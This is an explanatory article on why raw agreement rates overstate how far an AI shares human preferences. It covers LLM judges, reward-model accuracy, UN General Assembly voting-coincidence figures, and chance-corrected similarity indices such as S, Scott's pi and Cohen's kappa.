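# Why raw agreement rates mislead when measuring whether an AI shares human preferences

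## What is an agreement rate, and what is it supposed to show?

An agreement rate is the share of questions on which two judges give the same answer. If two doctors read 100 X-rays and reach the same verdict on 83 of them, their agreement rate is 83 percent. AI researchers test whether a model shares human preferences by asking the model and people the same questions and reporting how often their answers match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) describes agreement with human judgments as a common proxy for alignment, which is how well an AI system's goals and values fit those of people. The measure is inexpensive, easy to read and comparable across models, but what it means depends heavily on which questions are included. An AI can score above 90 percent while disagreeing with most people on most of the questions that people argue about.

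### Items, answers and preferences

An *item* is one question, vote, or pair of responses on which judges give comparable answers. A judge can be a person, a government or a machine, and a *judgment* is a judge's answer on one item. If two judges give the same answer on m of n items, their agreement rate is m/n. Researchers also call this number raw agreement or percent agreement, or accuracy when the human answers serve as the answer key.

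People can disagree with one another, so a researcher has to decide whose answer counts as the human one. Machidon and colleagues had three people label each item and used the majority's label. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines agreement between two types of judge as the chance that one randomly chosen judge of each type gives the same answer to a randomly chosen question. This choice can greatly change the agreement rate. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical evaluations, describes an AI judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time.

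A *base rate* is how often a judge gives a particular answer across all items. A moderator who approves 95 of every 100 posts has a base rate of 95 percent for "approve". A *consensus item* is one that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture a pet for fun. A *contested item* is one on which people disagree, such as whether the state should permit assisted dying. The difference is a matter of degree, so anyone who sorts items this way has to pick a cut-off.

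None of these terms refers to a preference, which is a judge's ranking of one option above another. Moral philosophy and decision theory both rely on the notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out, though they analyse it differently. Researchers can't observe a preference directly, so they treat the judge's answer as evidence of it. Political scientists do this openly when they read votes as "revealed preferences", and they know the risks. Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, list several reasons why a government might back a resolution it dislikes: peer pressure, a powerful state's threats or promises, vote trading across resolutions, or a wish not to look beaten at home.

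The gap between answer and preference is at least as wide for language models. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to four small models. When the software picked each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, one of them, Mistral 2, gave answers about as close to the American averages as those of another Western country. When the software always picked the most likely word, Mistral 2's answers were further from the American averages than Iranians' answers are. It is hard to say which set of answers, if either, reveals a preference.

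### Where AI researchers count matches

Many agreement rates are measured for *LLM judges*. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of system behind chatbots, and an LLM judge is one that grades or compares responses in place of a person. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers want to know whether a model can replace them. Zheng and colleagues ran the study whose method later studies followed. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, 58 people (mostly graduate students) compared the answers in pairs, and GPT-4, then a leading model, did the same. Where both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 matched the human choice 85 percent of the time, and two humans matched each other 81 percent of the time. Researchers now use the method well beyond chatbots. Li and colleagues found 134 studies of LLM judges in healthcare alone. They compared rates of agreement with experts from 13 of those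 studies, and the rates ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83.

*Reward models* are a second place to look, and here the stakes are higher, because a reward model's scores guide another model's training. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual recipe. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. From many such choices the reward model learns to give each response a score r, on the assumption that the chance of a person choosing response 1 over response 2 is

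$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer either one. If one response leads by two points, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is about 88 percent. To test the model, researchers count how often it gives the higher score to the response that a person chose. They call this agreement rate accuracy. *DualEval* (2026) reports it for two reward models in four domains, with figures from 57.3 percent (a public model on coding) to 87.5 percent (a proprietary model on mathematics).

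Studies of moral and political opinion put survey questions to a model and compare its answers with a population's. Libovický lists 25 studies that use standardized surveys on language models. Five report accuracy. Many of the others measure the distance between the model's answers and the population's, which accounts for near misses and for the spread of people's answers. Elle measures this distance for reward models, using 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls. Such distances are still averages over questions, so they depend on the choice of questions just as a plain count of matching answers does.

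### From matching answers to shared preferences

In all these settings, researchers are tempted to infer from matching answers that the preferences are shared. Zheng and colleagues make this inference in their abstract. They report over 80 percent agreement between LLM judges and humans, the same level as between humans, and conclude from this that LLM judges are a way to approximate human preferences.

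*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI concluded that their views were by and large "aligned" with those rankings. OpenAI also reported that the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and it acknowledged that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback.

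Judges who want the same things and answer sincerely will often give the same answers, so matching answers are some evidence of shared preferences. The strength of that evidence depends on how often judges match by chance because some answers are common, how much the choice of items affects the agreement rate, and how often different preferences lead to the same answer.

Two moderators who each approve 95 percent of posts will agree by chance on about 90 percent of them, even if neither reads any. Their agreement rate reflects how often each of them approves posts. Statisticians have indices that measure agreement against this chance level, but most headline figures in AI don't include them.

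The choice of items can change an agreement rate by more than most differences between models do. *Item selection* is whatever process decides which items enter the comparison, and it need not be deliberate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores 95.1 percent on RewardBench, long the standard test for such models, and 64.2 percent on a newer set of real human preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) found that LLM judges and people agreed roughly 70 percent of the time on a pool of three general datasets. On academic and legal advice from Reddit, agreement between GPT-5.1 and the site's users fell to about 30 percent, well below chance.

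The treatment of ties is also a form of item selection. The 85 percent agreement that Zheng and colleagues report for GPT-4 excludes every comparison in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Including those comparisons lowers the figure to 66 percent. Random answers would match 33 percent of the time with ties and 50 percent without. *DualEval* likewise counts only pairs with a clear human winner. Excluding ties is reasonable because a tie gives a reward model nothing to predict, but it also removes the items on which people found the choice hardest.

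The choice of items can lower the agreement rate as well as raise it. Two people with nearly identical tastes may well disagree when two responses are almost equally good, because something minor decides each choice. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human judges agreed about 70 percent of the time when the two chatbots being compared were close in overall quality, and nearly always when one was much better. A low rate on close calls is therefore poor evidence of different preferences.

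Answers can also match for different reasons. Machidon and colleagues describe a person and a model who both call an action wrong, the person because it breaks a trust and the model because it shows disrespect. They agree on that item but may disagree on one where someone breaks a trust respectfully. Libovický looked for signs of such differences in how answers to different questions are linked. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Survey data let a researcher measure such links between every pair of questions. In the setup that came closest to the average American answers, Mistral 2 had a pattern of links at a distance of 1.62 from the American one, while the distance between any two national populations in the study never exceeded 0.95. The test treats repeated runs of one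 model as separate respondents, which is debatable, but it shows that a model can match a population's average answers well and the links between them poorly.

### A thousand questions and three AIs

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items. Nearly everyone gives the same answer on 900 of them, and people are divided on the other 100. Three AIs, A, B and C, take the test. An AI "matches people" on an item when it gives the majority's answer. All three match on 99 percent of the consensus items. On the contested items, A matches 95 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 20 percent.

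| AI | Matches on 900 consensus items | Matches on 100 contested items | Agreement rate | Rate if half the items were contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 891 | 95 | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| B | 891 | 50 | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| C | 891 | 20 | 91.1% | 59.5% |

B does no better than chance on the questions that divide people, and C sides with the minority on four out of five of them. Yet C's agreement rate is 91.1 percent, which would look excellent to a reader used to the published figures above.

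If c is the share of contested items on which an AI matches the majority, its agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × c, or 0.891 + 0.1c. A ten-point difference on the contested items changes the total by one point, so the 75-point gap between A and C shrinks to 7.5. An AI that opposed the majority on every contested item would still score 89.1 percent. A smaller test makes the problem worse, because with 200 items in the same proportions, B and C differ by only six answers.

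The last column of the table changes only the mix of questions. Each AI matches people as often as before on each type of item, but C's overall rate drops from 91.1 to 59.5 percent while A's barely changes. Neither mix is correct for every purpose. If the aim is to predict how often an AI's answer will match the majority's on everyday questions, and nine in ten everyday questions are consensus items, then 91.1 is the right number. The consensus items are also useful because an AI that failed many of them would be alarming, but they cannot distinguish A from C. To know whether an AI would side with most people where people disagree, one has to look at the 100 contested items, because the overall rate mostly reflects the other 900.

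Scholars of international relations ran into the same problem long before chatbots, because they infer governments' preferences from votes in the United Nations General Assembly. The Assembly's agenda shifts with current conflicts. Häge and Hug stress that it adopts most resolutions by consensus, without a vote, so the usual voting data leave out much of what governments agree on. Häge had already objected in 2011, in *Choice or Circumstance?*, that the field's standard similarity index does not account for chance agreement.

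## How does the choice of questions change the figure? The case of UN votes

The UN General Assembly has 193 member states and can adopt a resolution in three ways. In a recorded vote, the minutes list each state's yes, no or abstention. In a non-recorded vote, they give only the totals. Most often, the chair asks whether a vote is necessary, nobody requests one, and the resolution passes by consensus. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby (2022), in *Decision-Making in the United Nations General Assembly*, found no non-recorded votes on resolutions between 1994 and 2021, so each resolution from that period has either a full list of votes or none.

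A resolution enters the usual voting data only if some government wanted a vote on it. This is item selection by the same governments whose preferences scholars want to infer from the data.

### How the State Department counts

Congress wants to know how often other governments vote as the United States does, and since 1984 the State Department has sent it an annual report with the answer. The Department calls the figure *voting coincidence*. The U.S. State Department's *Voting Practices in the United Nations* for 2005 gives the formula that it used until the report for 2017:

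$$\text{voting coincidence} = \frac{\text{identical votes}}{\text{identical votes} + \text{opposite votes}}$$

The voting coincidence rate leaves out abstentions, absences and consensus resolutions. The U.S. State Department's 2005 report records that Nepal voted the same way as the United States 12 times and the opposite way 66 times, with 11 abstentions and one absence, so its coincidence rate was 12/78, or 15.4 percent. Including all 183 consensus resolutions raises the reported rate to 74.5 percent.

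The higher figure relies on an estimate of attendance, because the UN keeps no attendance list for consensus decisions. The U.S. State Department's *Voting Practices in the United Nations* for 2008 assumes that each state was present for consensus decisions as often as for recorded votes. Nepal took part in 89 of 90 recorded votes, so it gets credit for about 181 of the 183 consensus resolutions. Its agreement rate is then (12 + 181)/(78 + 181), or 74.5 percent, for the same government and year as the lower figure.

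### Three figures for 2007

In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted 246 resolutions, 170 of them by consensus. The U.S. State Department's *Voting Practices at the United Nations* for that year reports three averages of how often other members agreed with the United States.

| What the Department counted | Average coincidence, 2007 |
|---|---|
| Contested votes | 18.3% |
| Votes it deemed important to US interests | 36% |
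| Contested votes and consensus resolutions | 73.5% |

A writer could accurately quote the top row to argue that the United States stands alone, or the bottom row to argue the opposite.

The extra agreement in the middle row may partly result from US lobbying. The law that requires the report defines important votes as those that directly affected important US interests and on which the United States lobbied extensively. These votes may also have covered subjects on which more governments already sided with the United States. The average can't separate these two explanations.

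Even within the top row, coincidence varied by subject, from 10.3 percent on arms control and 11.3 percent on the Middle East to 31.9 percent on human rights. A session with more votes on human rights and fewer on arms control would have produced a higher overall figure from the same governments with the same views. The overall figure can also move in the opposite direction from most of its parts. It fell from 23.6 percent in 2006 to 18.3 percent in 2007 because coincidence on arms control dropped from 29.5 to 10.3 percent, even though coincidence on the Middle East and human rights rose slightly.

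Counting consensus resolutions raises every country's score and brings the scores closer together. Israel, the member that voted most like the United States in 2007, scored 86.4 percent on votes alone, 68 points above the average. With consensus resolutions included, it scored 96.2 percent, 23 points above the average. Consensus items had the same effect on the scores of the three imaginary AIs in the previous section.

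The figures for 2024 have the same structure. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*, average coincidence was 46 percent on 95 contested resolutions, and the Assembly adopted another 247 by consensus. If each of those 247 counts as agreement, the average becomes

$$\frac{0.46 \times 95 + 247}{342} \approx 0.85$$

or about 85 percent. This is a calculation from the Department's totals and not a figure it publishes as its world average, though it does print combined rates country by country. Contested resolutions make up only 28 percent of the total, so a ten-point change in how governments vote on them moves the combined figure by less than three points.

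The same calculation for 2017, when coincidence was 31 percent on 93 contested resolutions and another 230 passed by consensus, gives about 80 percent. The public was given the 31 percent figure. Politicsweb's *Nikki Haley names and shames South Africa for UN voting* (2018) reprints the statement in which Haley, then the US ambassador to the UN, announced that other countries had voted with the United States "only 31 percent of the time" and then turned immediately to the share of the UN budget that Americans pay. Haley specified that the percentage came from the 93 resolutions that went to a vote, but a listener would need to know about the other 230 to see why that mattered.

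### Abstentions, absences and repeated votes

A government that doesn't want to vote yes or no can abstain, and whoever computes an agreement rate has to decide what that is worth. Under the old formula it was worth nothing, in the sense that the vote disappeared. The U.S. State Department's *Voting Practices in the United Nations 2017* (2018) changed this. If one of the two states abstained and the other didn't, the pair now got half a point:

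$$\text{voting coincidence} = \frac{\text{same} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{partial}}{\text{same} + \text{partial} + \text{opposite}}$$

In 2017 Mexico voted the same way as the United States 15 times and the opposite way 51 times, and on another 27 votes one of the two abstained. The old formula gives Mexico a score of 23 percent and the new one 31. Germany, with 36 identical votes, 30 opposite votes and 27 with one abstention, goes from 55 to 53 percent. The half points given for abstentions pull every score towards 50 percent, so they raise the score of a country that usually votes against the United States and slightly lower the score of one that usually votes with it.

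The Department defends the change by arguing, reasonably, that persuading a government to abstain when its regional bloc is voting no can take real effort and may be a step towards a yes. But counting an abstention as half an agreement is a convention. An abstention can be a polite no, a way to avoid a quarrel with a neighbour, or indifference, and these don't all sit midway between agreement and disagreement. AI researchers make a similar choice when they drop or keep comparisons that a judge calls a tie.

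The Department made a second change in the same report, which probably affected the average more. Before the Assembly votes on a whole resolution, it sometimes votes on individual paragraphs, as many as a dozen times for a contentious text. The Department stopped counting those votes. Together, the two changes lowered average coincidence for 2017 from 37 percent to 31, and for 2016 from the originally published 54.8 percent to 41. Half points can't explain the lower 2017 average, because most countries were well below 50 percent that year and half points raised their scores. Most of the difference must come from dropping the paragraph votes. The new method also shows a smaller decline between 2016 and 2017, ten points instead of almost 18.

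By its report for 2024, the U.S. State Department was giving half a point for absences too, reasoning that staying away is often deliberate, though often it is not. Venezuela and Afghanistan missed every vote in 2024 because they owed the UN money and had lost their right to vote. Half a point for each absence gave both countries a coincidence score of 50 percent, above the world average of 46 percent. In 2017, when Venezuela was voting, its score was 16 percent. The Department acknowledges that the true alignment of such countries is unknown, but a researcher who used the scores without reading the notes would conclude that Venezuela had moved much closer to the United States.

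Repeated votes on one issue also change the agreement rate. On 30 November 2017 the Assembly adopted five resolutions on Palestinian questions and a sixth on the Syrian Golan, which Israel occupies. A government that disagreed with the United States about the Israeli occupation could register that one disagreement six times in a day. Israeli-Palestinian issues were the subject of about a quarter of contested resolutions that year, and the U.S. State Department wrote that this was "skewing" the scores of countries that oppose them. By 2024, Israel-related resolutions made up about 16 percent.

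Suppose a state never votes with the United States on Israel and does so 40 percent of the time on everything else. If a quarter of the votes concern Israel, its voting coincidence with the United States is 30 percent. If only 16 percent do, the figure rises to about 34 percent, even though the state's positions haven't changed.

There seems to be some case for giving Israel heavy weight, since governments keep returning to the subject because they care about it, and a measure that ignored it would miss a real and lasting disagreement. But its actual weight depends on how many separate texts the sponsors bring to a vote, which is a poor guide to how much anyone cares, and certainly to what the United States cares about. *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated* (Coggins and Morse, 2024) notes that only one of the 30 resolutions that the Department had designated as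 important in the previous session concerned Israel.

### Two states that never change their votes

Häge and Hug constructed an example in which two states stay the same but the measured distance between them grows. It uses invented votes by the United States and the Soviet Union in a General Assembly that takes ten decisions in each of two years. Opposite votes count as one unit of disagreement, and a vote on which only one of the two abstains counts as half a unit.

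| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 5 | 5 |
| One of the two abstains | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite answers | 3 | 3 |
| Decisions by consensus, out of ten | 2 | 4 |
| Disagreement, consensus decisions kept | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Disagreement, consensus decisions dropped | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 |

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union changes its votes between the two years. In year 1, China votes against two resolutions that both superpowers support, and France abstains on them. In year 2, China and France support them too, so the two resolutions become consensus decisions, which the usual data leave out. The data therefore show two fewer agreements between the superpowers.

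Häge and Hug object that the agreement of two states should depend only on how those two states vote. If both voted yes, China's vote should not affect the measure of their agreement. The same objection applies to an AI test that keeps only contested items, because whether an item is contested depends on how other people answered it. The agreement rate between two judges can change when the researcher recruits a different panel, even if neither judge changes an answer.

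Dropping consensus decisions lowers every agreement rate, and it also distorts comparisons over time because the share of these decisions varies. Häge and Hug found that recorded votes on final resolutions made up between about a tenth and almost half of the total from 1945 to 2011. A researcher can't fix this by subtracting the same correction from every pair of countries, because the effect depends on how often the pair disagrees. Adding two consensus decisions to eight votes lowers a disagreement of 0.50 to 0.40, but a disagreement of 0.25 only to 0.20.

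Something like the reverse of their example happened in late 2025, when governments began calling votes on texts that used to pass without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* reports that the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, sent the Assembly 41 resolutions, all of which went to a recorded vote. In the Third Committee, which handles human rights and social questions, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, regretted that "almost all previously consensual resolutions" had gone to a vote that year.

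Suppose two states agree on 50 of 100 contested resolutions, and the Assembly adopts another 200 by consensus. Their agreement rate on votes alone is 50 percent. If a member state then requests a vote on 40 of the consensus texts and both states vote yes, that rate rises to 90 out of 140, or 64 percent, though neither has changed its position. If consensus resolutions are counted as agreement, the rate is 250 out of 300, or 83 percent, both before and after.

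Counting consensus decisions doesn't remove the influence of the agenda, though. If the Assembly adopts 100 more resolutions by consensus, the pair's combined rate rises from 83 to 88 percent, again with no change in what either state wants. Häge and Hug therefore recommend counting consensus decisions only together with a correction for chance agreement.

US policy changed in 2025 along with the agenda, so pairs that include the United States do not provide a clean test of agenda effects for that year. News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026) repeats a Japanese outlet's count that the United States opposed 90 percent of the resolutions that passed with a vote that year. In 2024 it opposed 54 percent. A fall in voting coincidence for 2025 would reflect both new questions and new American answers, and a raw agreement rate does not separate the two.

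### Should consensus decisions count as agreement?

Häge and Hug think consensus decisions should be counted. Any state that objects can ask for a vote, so a state's silence is evidence about its position. Someone who drops consensus decisions and treats the recorded votes as typical is in effect assuming that 20, 30 or even 40 percent of states privately opposed texts that none of them opposed in public. Häge and Hug find this less plausible than assuming that all states broadly favoured the texts.

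The UN General Assembly can also decide important matters by consensus. In 1988 the US State Department first included consensus decisions in its list of important ones, beginning with a resolution on the war in Afghanistan. For long stretches since then, the list has had more consensus decisions than votes. Sometimes a minor matter goes to a vote while more serious ones do not. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026) lists the 80th session's resolutions and Switzerland's votes on them. It shows that resolutions on human rights in North Korea and the treatment of the Rohingya in Myanmar passed without a vote, while the resolution on International Coffee Day passed by 150 votes to 1, with one abstention. A dataset of recorded votes would leave out the first two.

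On the opposing view, consensus is partly a product of the drafting. Sponsors circulate a draft, consult in private, and change the wording until nobody is willing to demand a vote. The final text may be one that every state can accept but few would have written. PBS's *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do* reports that in 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, similarly criticised the Assembly for passing resolutions that reflected "the lowest common denominator" of opinions.

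Delegates can also face pressure not to break a consensus. In December 2025, according to the United Nations, Sweden's delegate urged two delegations to withdraw their amendments to a resolution on emergency humanitarian aid, reminding them of its 33 years of consensus. A delegate who gives way to such an appeal hasn't changed their mind about the text. Häge and Hug concede that such pressures may lie behind consensus decisions more often than recorded yes votes, though they regard the difference as one of degree.

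In its report for 2024, the State Department says it has left consensus resolutions out of its main figure since 1984 because contested votes are "more revealing" about who supports US positions. It concedes that excluding consensus resolutions understates areas of general agreement, and it also prints the combined rates.

The 2025 votes are some evidence of how much dissent consensus had been hiding. On the Swiss list, 41 Third Committee resolutions went to a recorded vote, and 26 of them got at least 166 votes in favour and no more than four against. Some of the 26 may also have gone to a vote in earlier years, so this isn't a direct before-and-after comparison. But if consensus had routinely hidden large minorities, more of them would probably have appeared once governments had to vote. The agreement seems to have been mostly real, at least in the sense that nearly all governments were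 willing to vote yes on the record, though vote counts can't show how strongly they wanted the resolutions.

Much of the dispute goes away once the purpose of the comparison is clear. If every state attends every decision, counting consensus resolutions adds the same number of agreements to every pair. This shrinks the gaps between pairs within a year but doesn't change their ranking, so contested votes alone are enough to show which governments side with the United States when the Assembly divides. Measuring how much two governments agree overall, or whether they have grown closer over 20 years, requires including the consensus resolutions, which make up two thirds of the decisions.

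The choice of whether to count consensus decisions has changed research findings. In 2000, the economists Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that the United States gave more aid to countries that voted with it more often, measuring agreement by the share of common votes. Häge and Hug reran the analysis with two other indices, the S score and the chance-corrected kappa, each with and without consensus decisions. Of the four versions, only kappa with consensus decisions still showed a statistically significant link. In that same version, a similar link between voting with Japan and receiving more aid overall disappeared.

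For a long time, few researchers had the data to make this comparison. Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby's *United Nations General Assembly Decision-Making dataset* includes decisions taken without a vote, failed resolutions, and votes on amendments and paragraphs. It now covers more than 22,000 decisions from 1946 to 2023, with 1.2 million votes by individual countries. It also fills gaps in the recorded votes. The most widely used dataset had 100 final votes in which a whole resolution failed, and the new one has 212. Over two decades from the late 1970s, the older dataset had 30 recorded votes on paragraphs, while the new one has 311.

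Fjelstul and colleagues also collected corrections. Since 1954, delegations have been able to tell the UN after a vote that they had meant to vote differently, or how they would have voted had they been present. The first 48 sessions include 3,724 such cases. The researchers recommend ignoring these statements when studying who influences votes, because such a study tries to explain the vote itself, but suggest that it may be right to use them when studying what governments prefer.

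Fjelstul and colleagues repeated three published studies to see whether a more complete list of votes would change the results. In one of these studies, Kilby had tested whether countries that make concessions to the United States or Japan in Assembly votes receive larger loan payments from the Asian Development Bank. Kilby measured a concession as the difference between how often a country votes with the power in question on votes that the State Department deems important and how often it does so on other votes. With the original data, concessions to the United States predicted larger payments and concessions to Japan did not. With the new data, the result was reversed. Fjelstul and colleagues find the new result more plausible, since the bank has its headquarters in Asia and has always had a Japanese president.

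## How much agreement do base rates produce on their own?

Even a complete list of votes does not show how much of an agreement rate comes from base rates alone. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no items independently, so that knowing one judge's answer is no help in guessing the other's. If they say yes on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, they should both say yes on $p_1p_2$ of them and both say no on $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. The agreement rate to expect by chance is therefore

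$$P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

| Share of items on which each judge says yes | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 98% |

If two judges each say yes half the time, a 90 percent agreement rate is strong evidence that they have something in common, but if each says yes 95 percent of the time, it is slightly worse than chance. Chance agreement can also be very low. If one judge says yes on 90 percent of items and the other on 10 percent, they should agree on 18 percent of items by chance and can't agree on more than 20 percent.

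In 1955, William Scott published a correction for chance agreement for researchers who sort texts into categories. Jacob Cohen published another in 1960. Scholars of international relations used other measures of similarity for decades.

### From rank correlation to S

In 1975 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed measuring how similar two states' foreign policies are by comparing their alliances. Alliance records go back to 1816, 130 years before the first UN votes. Each country is an item, and a state's answer is the strength of its commitment to that country: 0 for none, 1 for an entente (a promise to consult), 2 for a neutrality or non-aggression pact, and 3 for a defence pact. Every state counts as having a defence pact with itself.

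Bueno de Mesquita compared the two lists of commitments with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation. To calculate it, a researcher goes through every pair of countries, say France and Italy. The pair is concordant if both states have the stronger commitment to the same one of the two, and discordant if they lean opposite ways. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of concordant pairs, $D$ is the number of discordant pairs, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. $T_1$ is the number of pairs in which the first state is equally committed to both countries, and $T_2$ is the same number for the second state.

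Miller (2021) reproduces a worked example from 1914, with 20 European states as the items. The last column, used later, gives each country's share of Europe's military and industrial capability.

| Country | Germany's commitment | Russia's commitment | Share of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Russia | 0 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Britain | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| France | 0 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Austria-Hungary | 3 | 0 | 0.08 |
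| Italy | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Romania | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 13 others | 0 | 0 | 0.12 in total |

Of the 190 pairs of countries, 13 are concordant and 11 discordant, which makes tau-b 2/66, or 0.03. By this measure, Germany's alliances were almost unrelated to Russia's.

The example comes from "Tau-b or Not Tau-b", a 1999 article in which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected that tau-b measures the wrong thing. It shows whether two states rank other countries in the same order, and not whether they have the same commitments. If one state had defence pacts with exactly the countries with which another had only ententes, tau-b would be 1, leaving aside each state's entry for itself. Signorino and Ritter proposed adding up the differences between the two lists instead:

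$$S = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i |x_i - y_i|}{n\,d_{\max}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two states' commitments to country $i$, $n$ is the number of countries, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference on one country. S is 1 when the lists are identical and −1 when they differ as much as possible for every country.

For Germany and Russia, the differences add up to 18 out of a possible 60, so S is 1 − 2 × 0.3, or 0.4. That score suggests friendly relations, but the two states went to war with each other that August. S is positive only because it includes the 13 countries with which neither had an alliance. On the other seven, the differences add up to 18 out of 21, and S is −0.71.

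Signorino and Ritter knew that shared non-alliances were a problem, and suggested weighting each country by its capability. With the weights in the table, S falls to −0.46, which looks much more sensible for 1914. But these weights give most countries almost no influence on the score. According to *Choice or Circumstance?*, the five largest powers contributed more than half of the total in 1985. Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, notes that 176 of the 195 states in 2016 each had less than one percent of the world's capability. With these weights, the similarity of Israel and Jordan in 1950 depends more on their agreement about India than on their agreement about Egypt.

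S nevertheless replaced tau-b as the standard measure. *Comparing measures of political similarity* (Bennett and Rupert, 2003) compared the two across many places and years, because nobody yet knew how much the choice mattered in practice. Scholars are still refining both. *Concept and measurement* (2024) proposes an index like tau-b that weights countries by capability.

### Why Britain looked closer to China

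Häge's objection in *Choice or Circumstance?* begins with a result that few historians would accept. Häge used alliance data for 1950 to 1990 to calculate S between Britain and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. Throughout the period, Britain scored considerably higher with China than with the United States. Its score with the Soviet Union was close to its score with the United States and sometimes higher.

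An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a world of 100 countries, Britain has 15 allies and the United States has 40, including all of Britain's. China has three allies, none of them Britain's.

| | Britain and the United States | Britain and China |
|---|---|---|
| Allies in common | 15 | 0 |
| Countries allied with only one of the two | 25 | 18 |
| Countries allied with neither | 60 | 82 |
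| Agreement rate | 75% | 82% |
| S | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Britain shares all its allies with the United States and none with China, but its S score is higher with China. Most of the score for Britain and China comes from the 82 countries with which neither has an alliance. Britain's score with the United States is lower because the United States has 25 allies that Britain lacks.

Häge admits that plausibility is a weak standard for choosing an index, and a researcher who relied on it alone could pick whichever index confirmed what they already believed. The case against S is stronger because its formula explains the odd result. Alliances are rare, so most pairs of states agree on most countries because neither state is allied with them.

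### Three assumptions about chance

Häge's remedy was to compare the disagreement between two states with the disagreement to expect by chance. Frans Stokman had made a similar suggestion for UN votes in 1977, but S, which has no such correction, was the index that caught on. The general form is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, meaning the share of items on which two judges differ, and $D_e$ is the share on which they would differ by chance. The observed agreement rate $P_o$ is $1 - D_o$, and the agreement expected by chance $P_e$ is $1 - D_e$. Substituting these gives an equivalent formula in terms of agreement, which Warrens (2008), in *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*, uses:

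$$\text{similarity} = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The top of the fraction is how far the judges' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is how far it could exceed chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative score means less agreement than chance. Two content moderators who each approve 95 percent of posts and agree on 95 percent of them score (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47, which is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

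Häge and Hug use random, independent voting as a benchmark, which doesn't imply that governments vote at random. The agreement expected by chance depends on the assumed base rates, and S, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa differ only in that assumption.

Under S, $D_e$ is always one half. For yes-or-no data, this is the disagreement to expect if each state is as likely as not to ally with any given country, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the general formula gives

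$$S = 1 - \frac{D_o}{0.5} = 1 - 2D_o = 2P_o - 1$$

On yes-or-no data, S is just the agreement rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Signorino and Ritter's formula implies this correction for chance, though they did not set out to make one.

Scott's pi uses one base rate for both states, the average of the two observed rates. If $\bar{p} = (p_1 + p_2)/2$, then

$$D_e = 2\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p})$$

Cohen's kappa uses each state's own base rate. The states differ by chance when one has an alliance and the other does not, so

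$$D_e = p_1(1 - p_2) + p_2(1 - p_1)$$

Warrens proves that pi is never higher than kappa. For yes-or-no data, kappa's expected disagreement exceeds pi's by $(p_1 - p_2)^2/2$, which can't be negative. The two indices are therefore the same when the base rates are equal, and kappa rises above pi as the base rates move apart. Pi is never higher than S either, because $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ is at most one half. Kappa can be higher or lower than S.

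Warrens also shows that ten indices of agreement, including the raw agreement rate, become identical after correction for chance, provided that the correction uses the same $P_e$ each time. How we define the agreement expected by chance therefore matters more than which of these indices we correct.

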